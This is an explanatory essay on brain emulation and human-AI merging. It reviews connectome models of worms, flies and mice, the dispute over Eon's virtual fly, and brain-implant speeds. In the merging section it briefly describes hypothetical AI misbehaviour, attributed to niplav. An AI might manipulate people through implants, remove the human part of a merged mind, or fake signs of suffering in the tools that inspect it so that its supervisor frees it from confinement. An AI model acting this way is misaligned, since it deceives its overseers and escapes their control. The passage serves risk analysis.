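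Byrnes's reasoning makes Eth's preferred technology look worse. Eth wants more work on *nanoscale neural probes*, tiny devices that would record activity inside the cells of a living brain. He believes emulation is unlikely without them, whereas neuromorphic AI might not need them, so developing them should favour emulation. He concedes that they might also help neuromorphic AI to overtake AI designed from the ground up. But he expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, which would make it easier to change which comes first.

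The probes would show neurons changing as they learn, which a wiring map can't. That makes them valuable for emulation, but also a good way to discover the learning algorithms that Byrnes wants left undiscovered for as long as possible. Eth's argument also depends on other kinds of AI not arriving soon. If they do, it hardly matters whether emulation or neuromorphic AI would have come first.

### How much spillover to expect

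Few people have tried to quantify the spillover from emulation research to AI. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives roughly 0.2% of a year, or a little under a day. Lower and higher assumptions give a range from a fifth of a day to four days.

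The estimate deserves limited trust. It comes from an appendix written mostly by an AI model, Claude, and neither of its main inputs is a measurement. The 3% rests partly on a list of 20 major advances in deep learning, of which only two drew heavily on neuroscience, both before 1990. That record is good evidence that ordinary neuroscience contributes little to AI now, but weaker evidence about a project that came close to emulating a person, because no past project has come close and nobody has yet made the discoveries that would matter most.

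An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. If a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing something that brought superintelligence forward by three years, the average effect would again be about a day, but the actual effect would be either three years or nothing.

Still, given the estimate, a modest grant for brain research seems unlikely to do much harm. It would probably do little good either, since according to the same memo the $100 million would bring emulation forward by only about a third of a month. A programme large enough to change which technology comes first would also be large enough for spillover to matter.

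80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable to someone who is pessimistic about other AI, but only if they also think the research would make emulation substantially more likely to come first. The organisation adds that emulation should give some warning, because researchers will very probably emulate simple animals such as roundworms before people. Society would then have time to prepare for uploads, though AI developers would also learn when the methods had started to work.

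*Superintelligence 27* adds that the case for promoting emulation is stronger if emulation and other AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because promotion can then change which comes first. If other AI is well ahead, promoting emulation can help only if something holds other AI back. An international ban on building other AI would do so, and might give emulation researchers the years they need. But the argument from competition favors uploads on the grounds that no ban can last, so anyone who accepts it can't also rely on a ban to give researchers that time.

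## What laboratories have shown about emulating brains

Nobody has yet emulated any animal faithfully, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers mapped in 1986. But laboratories have carried out each step of the process on at least some animals, so it is now fairly clear which steps are hard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work on five species, from the worm to humans.

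### From a living brain to a program

The process starts while the animal is alive, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Electrodes can time a neuron's *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons, to within a millisecond, but only in a few hundred to a few thousand cells. Calcium imaging, in which genetically altered neurons glow when active, can cover about a million cells in a mouse's cortex, but it is often too slow to pick out single spikes. With *optogenetics*, researchers can also make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off to see how each one affects the others.

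Mapping a brain's wiring requires dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs each slice in enough detail to show individual *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the maps at this level of detail. It captures the shapes of cells well but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. That chemistry helps determine how strong a connection is.

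In *expansion microscopy*, researchers enlarge the tissue instead of using a finer microscope. They infuse it with a swelling polymer, which can enlarge it to twenty times its original size, and then image it with a light microscope. They can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, so the same images show both the wiring and some of the chemistry. The method has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, which is enough to trace tightly packed neurons. In separate experiments, the fastest expansion systems have imaged whole mouse brains, but at lower resolution.

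Software then traces each neuron through the images. It sometimes splits one cell in two or joins two cells together, and people have to correct the mistakes. Proofreading the first version of a complete fly connectome took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a possible shortcut from the nonprofit E11 Bio, whose protein "barcodes" make each neuron light up in a distinct colour. Software could then match the pieces of a broken trace by their colours.

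The result is a table of how many synapses run from each neuron to every other. To turn the table into a program, modellers need a rule for when a neuron fires. Many use the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and sends a spike when the total reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, the input to neuron *i* at any moment is:

input to *i* = *w* × the sum, over all neurons *j*, of *A*<sub>ij</sub> × *s*<sub>j</sub>

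Here, *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit it. *s*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if neuron *j* has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and *w* is a constant that converts synapses into charge. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the threshold is 10. A neuron receives 30 excitatory synapses from one cell and 12 inhibitory synapses from another. If only the first cell fires, the input is 15 and the neuron fires too. If both cells fire, the input is 9 and the neuron doesn't fire.

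More realistic models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles in and out. But each added detail adds another number that modellers must measure or guess. They usually adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings.

Finally, researchers connect the program to a simulated or robotic body and test it. They can compare its activity with recordings they didn't use to fit it, or its movements with the animal's. They can also disturb the same neurons in the program and the animal and see whether both respond the same way.

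### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the right outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. In their example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that she had none. By this definition, a chatbot trained on human writing is a simulation of people.

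The project's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, defines a *minimal brain emulation* as a model that meets five conditions:

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the variety of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least *point neurons*, which have no shape but do respond to inputs over time. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one.
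- It operates at the timescale of spikes.

The website counts a model as covering the whole brain if it includes 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. The full report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons.

None of these conditions requires the model to learn, so its connections could stay fixed for as long as it ran. The definition also doesn't require *neuromodulators* (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons behave), a body, or any resemblance to a particular individual. Zanichelli and colleagues include learning and personality in their wider scheme for comparing models, and they warn that a model could meet the minimum and still be inaccurate. The definition is a reasonable target for research on flies, but it is far too low a standard for an upload. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses a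 more demanding definition, in which a digital twin recreates a single brain and can learn and adapt as the original would.

The report's main technical finding is that lack of data is a more fundamental obstacle to brain emulation than lack of computing power. No laboratory has recorded every spike from a whole brain in any species. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to show individual spikes. Very few animals have had both their wiring mapped and their brain activity recorded.

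This imbalance will probably get worse. Researchers can take years to map preserved tissue, but they have to record activity in a living brain without damaging it, and physical limits restrict how many neurons they can reach. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then infer the function of larger brains from their structure. Any plan to upload people by scanning dead brains depends on this kind of inference, because nobody could record all 86 billion of a person's neurons beforehand.

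### The worm

The adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring, or connectome, roughly ten times. If a connectome were enough to emulate a nervous system, somebody would probably have emulated this worm's decades ago.

A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues helps explain why nobody has emulated the brain of the worm C. elegans. They used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, whose effects last from seconds to hours. The worm's genes encode over 300 of them, and a map of synapses doesn't show where they go.

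Lei Ma's team published BAAIWorm, one of the most complete worm models, in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The paper, *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, describes a model of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. The team gave each neuron a realistic shape and ion channels, then connected the neurons according to the worm's connectome. The structure was right but the network didn't behave realistically, so the team adjusted the model further. They then connected it to a soft simulated body in a three-dimensional world, where it zigzagged towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does.

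BAAIWorm is more detailed than most fly models, and its body and brain influence each other continuously. But it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and besides zigzagging, real worms search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. The model also needed further adjustment, which means that correct wiring and plausible cells didn't produce realistic activity by themselves.

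Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best network could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds.

### The fly

The fruit fly has given better results than the worm, even though its brain is several hundred times larger. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the entire brain based on it.

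Their model is simple. Every neuron follows the integrate-and-fire rule with the same threshold and timing. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. Connections that excite are positive and those that inhibit are negative, which the team inferred from the transmitter each neuron probably uses. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. They also used the model to identify pathways involved in grooming.

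This is good evidence that a fly's wiring contains a lot of information about what its brain does. The model has no body that could make its output look lifelike, and researchers could check its predictions against experiments on real flies. But the model doesn't learn, and because all its neurons have the same properties, it arguably doesn't meet even the minimal definition, which requires a variety of cell types.

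The original connectome also left out the *ventral nerve cord*, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into coordinated movements of the legs and wings. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord together, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports. The paper, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, found that the neurons controlling each part of the body take their input mainly from sensors in the same part. Long-range circuits link these local loops. An emulation of the brain alone would therefore leave out much of what controls the fly.

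*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September that Google and the research institute Janelia had published a complete map, or connectome, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. Within days, people were posting videos of the connectome playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't connect sensing to movement through the fly's own circuits. The maker of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that the program had learned a single track and couldn't play others. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the controller may have produced most of the behavior.

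### Eon's virtual fly

The same problem had already caused an argument in March 2026. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains so that people can flourish alongside superintelligence, released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating banana. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result an upload and, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from only four ingredients: the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire rule.

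Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. Shiu, who now works at Eon, and his colleagues connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the antennae, for example, the program activates the brain model's touch neurons and calculates how the activity spreads. If it reaches certain *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, a separate controller makes the legs perform the grooming movement. The dust then stops affecting the senses.

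Other researchers had already trained the controllers to imitate real flies' movements, and Eon modified them slightly. The brain model selects actions and influences speed and direction, using only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The company describes the model's visual activity, which appears prominently in the video, as somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

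*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the announcement, argues that a few rules could replace the connectome without changing the video much: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a similar point. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

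Brunton's result shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. It doesn't show that the connectome in Eon's fly had no effect, because her team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set that link by hand and used neurons that biologists had already tied to particular behaviours. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests testing whether a randomly connected brain could produce the same behaviour. If a simulated fly with a scrambled connectome still fed and groomed at the right moments, the real wiring would explain little of its behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at Janelia, complained that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

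Even people who want uploading to succeed objected. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed criteria for judging such claims. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels, but on that view Shiu's original model was already a partial upload in 2024. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

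The 91% figure doesn't show much either, because a score like this depends on which behaviours someone chose to test. A model could do well on feeding and grooming but be unable to court a mate or remember a smell. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

### The mouse

Learning shapes what a mouse's cortex does much more than what a fly's brain does, so mouse experiments are more relevant to people. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a male mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, and it is rare to have both a map and recordings from one animal. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

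The volume is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Most neurons near its edges connect to cells outside it, so researchers modeling the cube have to guess many of its inputs. The model could not be expected to reproduce any of the mouse's behavior, but it is useful for learning how wiring relates to activity in a mammal.

Much larger simulations exist, but they aren't copies of any brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse's cortex, so the modellers used databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The model therefore represents a typical mouse's cortex and doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories.

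Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny comments that a simulation as large as a brain may still not simulate one. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

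### Why learning is the hardest part

Researchers know even less about the update rules than about the wiring. A connectome records the wiring at a single moment. It might show that one neuron has 12 synapses onto another, but not whether there were eight last week or what would make it 15 next week. To observe a rule, researchers would have to image the same synapses before and after the animal learned something, and record its neurons' activity in between. High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so they can do it only once. Microscopes for living animals can follow some synapses over days, but in less detail and in only a tiny part of the brain.

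Suppose a synapse has a strength of 10 when researchers scan it. Perhaps it gains 1 each time the two neurons it connects fire together, or only when dopamine is also present. Either rule could have produced the 10. Two emulations built from this scan, one with each rule, would start identical. But after the two neurons had fired together five times without dopamine, the synapse would have a strength of 15 in one emulation and 10 in the other. A brain has a vast number of synapses, and the real rules are probably much more complicated.

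Comparing different animals only partly solves the problem. Researchers have mapped worms at five stages of development, but each map comes from a different worm. Some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms, so it is hard to tell which differences come from growth or experience and which were there all along. This difficulty would be much greater in people, whose brains vary more.

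Recordings of neural activity are also too short to show much learning, which in humans goes on for decades. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. A worm lives for about two weeks, so each recording covered less than a thousandth of its life.

The best hope is that the rules depend on the type of neuron, not the individual. Researchers could then work them out gradually, from experiments on many animals and on samples of living tissue, and apply them to a person's connectome after identifying the type of each cell. Expansion microscopy would help because it can show some of the proteins that distinguish cell types. This approach may well work, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for a whole brain of any size.

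### From animals to people

The fly results are encouraging evidence that a scan might recover a lot, but flies are a favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that wiring accounts for most of what they do. A model with fixed connections can therefore do well on a fly's innate reflexes. But the things that make a person worth copying, such as her memories and attachments, are mostly learned.

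Eon's fly also isn't a copy of any individual. Its wiring comes from one fly, its body from a scan of another, and its walking style from recordings of other flies. Mixing sources is harmless for studying how flies feed. A human upload would also need some data from other sources, since nobody could measure how every one of a person's neurons behaved while she was alive. These experiments don't show how much outside data could be used without losing her personality.

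Some people expect larger brains to tolerate rough copying better. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each neuron in a worm has its own job, whereas neurons in a large brain are more interchangeable, so simplified models of them might be good enough. Another reader replied that this depends on the kind of error. If a neuron has 10,000 equal inputs and each is wrong by about 10% at random, the errors mostly cancel out, leaving the total wrong by about 0.1%. But if every input is 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong. A tiny dose of LSD can transform someone's experience because it affects many synapses in a similar way, and a mistake in one common type of receptor might have a similar effect on an emulation. The first reader answered that tests on small groups of neurons would reveal such a mistake. That seems plausible for large errors that appear immediately,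 but less plausible for errors in how neurons change over months.

Recent plans for human brains may avoid some of these problems by aiming for a simulation instead of an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that Stanford scientists intend to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on them, although questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. If the data come from living people, they can't include a map of all their synapses, but a model trained on them might still predict how a brain responds and be valuable to medicine.

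A better early test of uploading would use a fly that has learned something. Researchers could train some flies to avoid a smell, leave others untrained, and emulate both groups from scans without telling the modellers which were which. If only the emulations of trained flies avoided the smell, the scans would have preserved a memory. The researchers could then try to train the emulations to avoid a new smell, which would test the rules for how they learn. No model of a fly has passed such a test. Passing it would be a major advance, though remembering a smell is far simpler than staying loyal to other people for decades.

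## What brain implants and human-AI team experiments show about merging

Merging would avoid the hardest part of emulation, which is discovering the brain's update rules, because the living brain would go on learning. Engineers would only have to connect it to an AI. About a hundred people had received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). They use the devices mostly to operate computers and communicate, which paralysis had made difficult or impossible.

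Brain implant trials measure how much information can pass from a brain to a machine, though nobody designed them to test merging. Other experiments, using ordinary screens and keyboards, measure whether people and AI do better together than apart. Both matter to the argument from competition, which depends on merged people keeping up with AI.

### What merging could mean

The least ambitious meaning of merging is a faster link between a person and an AI. The person would give instructions and check the AI's work as people do now, but through an implant instead of a keyboard. niplav points out that somebody typing can already do everything this link would allow, including rating an AI's answers and inspecting its inner workings. The link would make these tasks faster but wouldn't add a new way to make the AI safe.

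In the closer forms of merging that niplav considers, the AI takes its values from signals in a person's brain or leaves its long-term planning to her. She might also follow its reasoning as it happens and approve or reject each step, which could let her catch the AI hiding something. The AI might also leave all predictions about people to humans, since an AI that never learned how people think would presumably be worse at manipulating them.

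Musk's version goes furthest. In Urban's account, Musk expects the AI to become as much a part of the self as the limbic system, so that a person would no more separate herself from it than she would say "my limbic system is hungry" instead of "I'm hungry". If the AI solved a problem, she would feel that she had solved it, and if it disagreed with her plan, she would feel she was arguing with herself. Urban struggled to imagine this at first because he kept picturing somebody else's voice in his head.

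But hunger also gets people to eat things they had decided not to eat. An impulse can feel like one's own without being under one's control. If an AI's suggestions felt like a person's own ideas, they would be harder to doubt than suggestions on a screen. It is a separate question whether someone merged with such an AI would still be the same person.

### What the critics predict

It is easy to turn the main objections to merging into predictions:

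- A faster link gives people a fixed advantage, which AI soon outgrows.
- Once the AI is better than the person at a task, the person holds the pair back.
- The human share of a merged mind shrinks until it hardly matters.
- An AI with aims of its own has a reason to remove the human part.
- A device that can write to the brain lets an AI manipulate the person.

The prediction about the human share comes from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He thought a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid of the two would hardly differ from a pure AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his argument in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI. niplav makes versions of the other four objections.

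The claim about a fixed advantage is mostly arithmetic. niplav's example is a link that makes a supervisor twice as fast, which stops helping once the AI is also twice as fast. More generally, if a link makes her *k* times faster and the AI's speed doubles every *d* months, the link keeps her from falling behind for this long:

months gained = *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k*

If an AI's speed doubles every year, a brain-computer link that makes a person twice as fast offsets one year of the AI's progress. A tenfold speedup offsets about three years and four months, and a thousandfold speedup about ten years.

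These figures are generous, because a link speeds up only communication. Suppose a supervisor takes 55 seconds to understand an AI's decision and 5 to type her answer. An instant link would save the 5 seconds and make her about 9% faster. To save much more time, an implant would have to help her understand the decision, which is far harder than transmitting her answer.

### Moving a cursor

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its roughly 1,000 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software then learns which signals go with which intended movements. To move a cursor, a participant first tries to move his paralysed hand. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own announcements, within minutes he stops thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where he wants.

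This is the closest these trials come to the layer Musk describes, which would feel like part of the self. But drivers feel much the same about a familiar car, and a cursor makes no decisions of its own.

Engineers measure this kind of control in bits per second. In a common test, the participant selects targets on a grid, and engineers calculate the rate as follows:

bits per second = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

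Here, *N* is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits, so 69 correct selections in a minute with no mistakes give about 11.3 bits per second.

Three people with earlier implants selected targets at 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second in a 2017 study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024 and had reached 4.61 bits per second by that March, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, by Neuralink's figures, so its best user can now select targets slightly faster than they do. Neuralink measured its users' speeds itself, and typical sessions are slower than the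 record.

The threads of Arbaugh's implant partly pulled out of his brain, and Musk said 10–15% of the implant still worked. Neuralink has since reported a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious harm caused by the device. It has also used 50,000 hours of brain recordings to train software that keeps working for weeks without recalibration.

Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that the FDA has let Neuralink start the kind of trial that could support an application to sell its implant. By that point, in November 2026, more than 30 people had received one. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that permission to run a trial is not approval of the device, and notes that the company hadn't said how many people would take part.

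### Typing and speaking

Speech implants record from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into the sounds that make up words, then into sentences, which a computer can read aloud in a copy of the person's old voice. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink calibrated its system for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He first spoke sentences aloud as well as he could, then mouthed them, and finally only imagined saying them. This shows that the software can decode words he means to say, but not that it can read thoughts he hasn't put into words.

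The best-documented user is Casey Harrell, who also has ALS and joined a trial run by the University of California, Davis. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* reported in 2024 that he could converse at about 32 words per minute, with 97.5% accuracy over more than eight months. A study published in June 2026 covered his use of the implant at home. He can rate and correct each sentence, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains. In tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. He produced more than 183,000 everyday sentences and rated 92% of them as accurate or mostly correct.

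Neuralink's speech implant is faster but less well tested. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words per minute with a 5.8% error rate, in preliminary results from the company. People can also type by trying to move their fingers or imagining the movement. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words per minute this way, and that the company is aiming for 140 with speech. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a separate trial in which one of two participants typed at up to 22 words per minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters per minute, or about 9 words, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type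 their thoughts*.

The table below compares text with cursor movements on the assumption that a word has five letters and each letter carries one bit of information. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit on average.

| Implant and task | Whose result | Reported speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | Record for one user | 11.32 bits per second | 11.3 |
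| Neuralink, speech | One participant | 75 words per minute | 6.3 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | Fastest participants | 40 words per minute | 3.3 |
| UC Davis, speech (2024) | One participant | 32 words per minute | 2.7 |
| Brown University, attempted finger movements | Faster of two participants | 22 words per minute | 1.8 |

Some of this accuracy comes from AI. In the typing trial, a language model chooses the final words, so if the brain signal could mean either "home" or "comb", the model picks whichever fits the sentence. This helps when the person means the more likely word. Such guessing would be more worrying in a closer merger, because an AI that fills gaps with what people usually want will sometimes miss what is unusual about the person using it.

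The nearest thing to a merger with AI so far is a prototype that Neuralink tried with one participant in its speech trial. According to Tesla Mag, he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, carries it out on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published data on the prototype's speed, accuracy or reliability. This could greatly help someone who can't move or speak, but it gives them roughly what other people get by talking to a phone.

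### Ten bits a second

Faster implants may not help much if the brain itself is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist at 120 words per minute types ten letters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per letter. They find similar rates in other activities, such as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

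Zheng and Meister therefore expect an implant to also carry about 10 bits per second, and suggest that Musk might as well use a telephone. Social Capital, an investment firm, draws the opposite conclusion from the same two numbers. It compares the brain to a fibre-optic connection whose owner can reply only through a dial-up modem, and says people need an upgrade.

An upgrade would work if the muscles were the bottleneck. Implants test this directly because they bypass the muscles, and after nearly three years of rapid improvement, Neuralink's best user is only a little faster than someone using a mouse. This fits Zheng and Meister's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the electrodes pick up signals from only a tiny part of the brain, and the speed record has more than doubled since March 2024 and could keep rising.

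In August 2024, Musk predicted that Neuralink's implant would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In October 2026 he wrote that its output would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years". Paradromics' *Think Fast* already claims over 200 bits per second for a rival implant, on a test that the company designed. But a device may be able to transmit more information than its user can produce. If somebody used an implant to make deliberate choices at 50 bits per second for an hour, that would be strong evidence against Zheng and Meister's limit.

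Even then, the human side of a merger would be slow. At 10 bits per second, a person working for eight hours can express about 288,000 bits, roughly the text of a short novel. At 100 bits per second, she could express ten short novels in the same eight hours. That would be a large improvement for a person, but an AI running on many computers can write ten novels within an hour.

The limit applies to what people deliberately express. An implant might also pick up involuntary reactions, such as surprise, and so collect more than 10 bits per second without making anyone think faster. That could be useful for learning what people value, but it wouldn't help them keep up with AI.

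### Devices that write to the brain

All these implants read from the brain. Musk's extra layer would also have to write to it, since an AI's answer can't feel like one's own idea unless the AI can send it directly to the brain. Writing is much less advanced than reading. Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight for people with impaired vision, but as of late October 2026 the company hadn't given a date for trying it in people, according to Tesla Mag.

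Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is more explicit about wanting to combine human and artificial intelligence. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue, and says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Infobae reports that by October it had not said what products it planned. Its predecessor team had used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries, a promising start but still far from enabling a conversation with an AI.

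Ultrasound can measure brain activity indirectly. The waves bounce off moving blood cells and show where blood flow has increased, which happens where neurons are active. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from a company building such devices, says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million points throughout it. However, blood flow changes slowly. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) identifies that delay as a problem for an interactive device, so ultrasound may be better for tracking someone's mood than for transcribing words.

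The same waves can stimulate neurons or quieten them, depending on the settings. Avvenire describes an experiment on people with severe opioid addiction, in which a single 20-minute session aimed at a small area deep in the brain reduced their craving for up to 90 days. If larger trials confirm this, it will be wonderful for patients. It also makes the worry about manipulation more concrete, because the treatment changed what people wanted without giving them any reason to want opioids less. No AI was involved, and nobody has shown that an AI could use such a device against its owner, but somebody else could tamper with a brain that doctors can treat this way.

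niplav thinks people would be poorly defended against tampering. Humans evolved among others who tried to fool them with words, so they have some resistance to lies and flattery, but nothing in their evolution prepared them for an opponent who could adjust their neurons. A device that only reads would avoid this danger. It would also rule out Musk's kind of merging, so the version that promises the most is also the riskiest.

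A read-only link still leaves the person open to ordinary manipulation, which could happen as easily through a screen as through an implant. For example, niplav suggests that an AI that knew what tools its supervisor used to inspect it might alter its own workings so that the tools appeared to show it suffering from its confinement. The supervisor might then let it out from pity.

Humans, as well as a hostile AI, could manipulate people through their implants. Whoever designs or controls an implant decides what it reads and writes, and a dictator could use that power on prisoners or on a whole population. If everybody had merged with AI, much would depend on who supplied the software updates.

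### Whether people still add anything

The prediction that people will hold a better AI back has the most evidence, because researchers can test it without surgery. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average, they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

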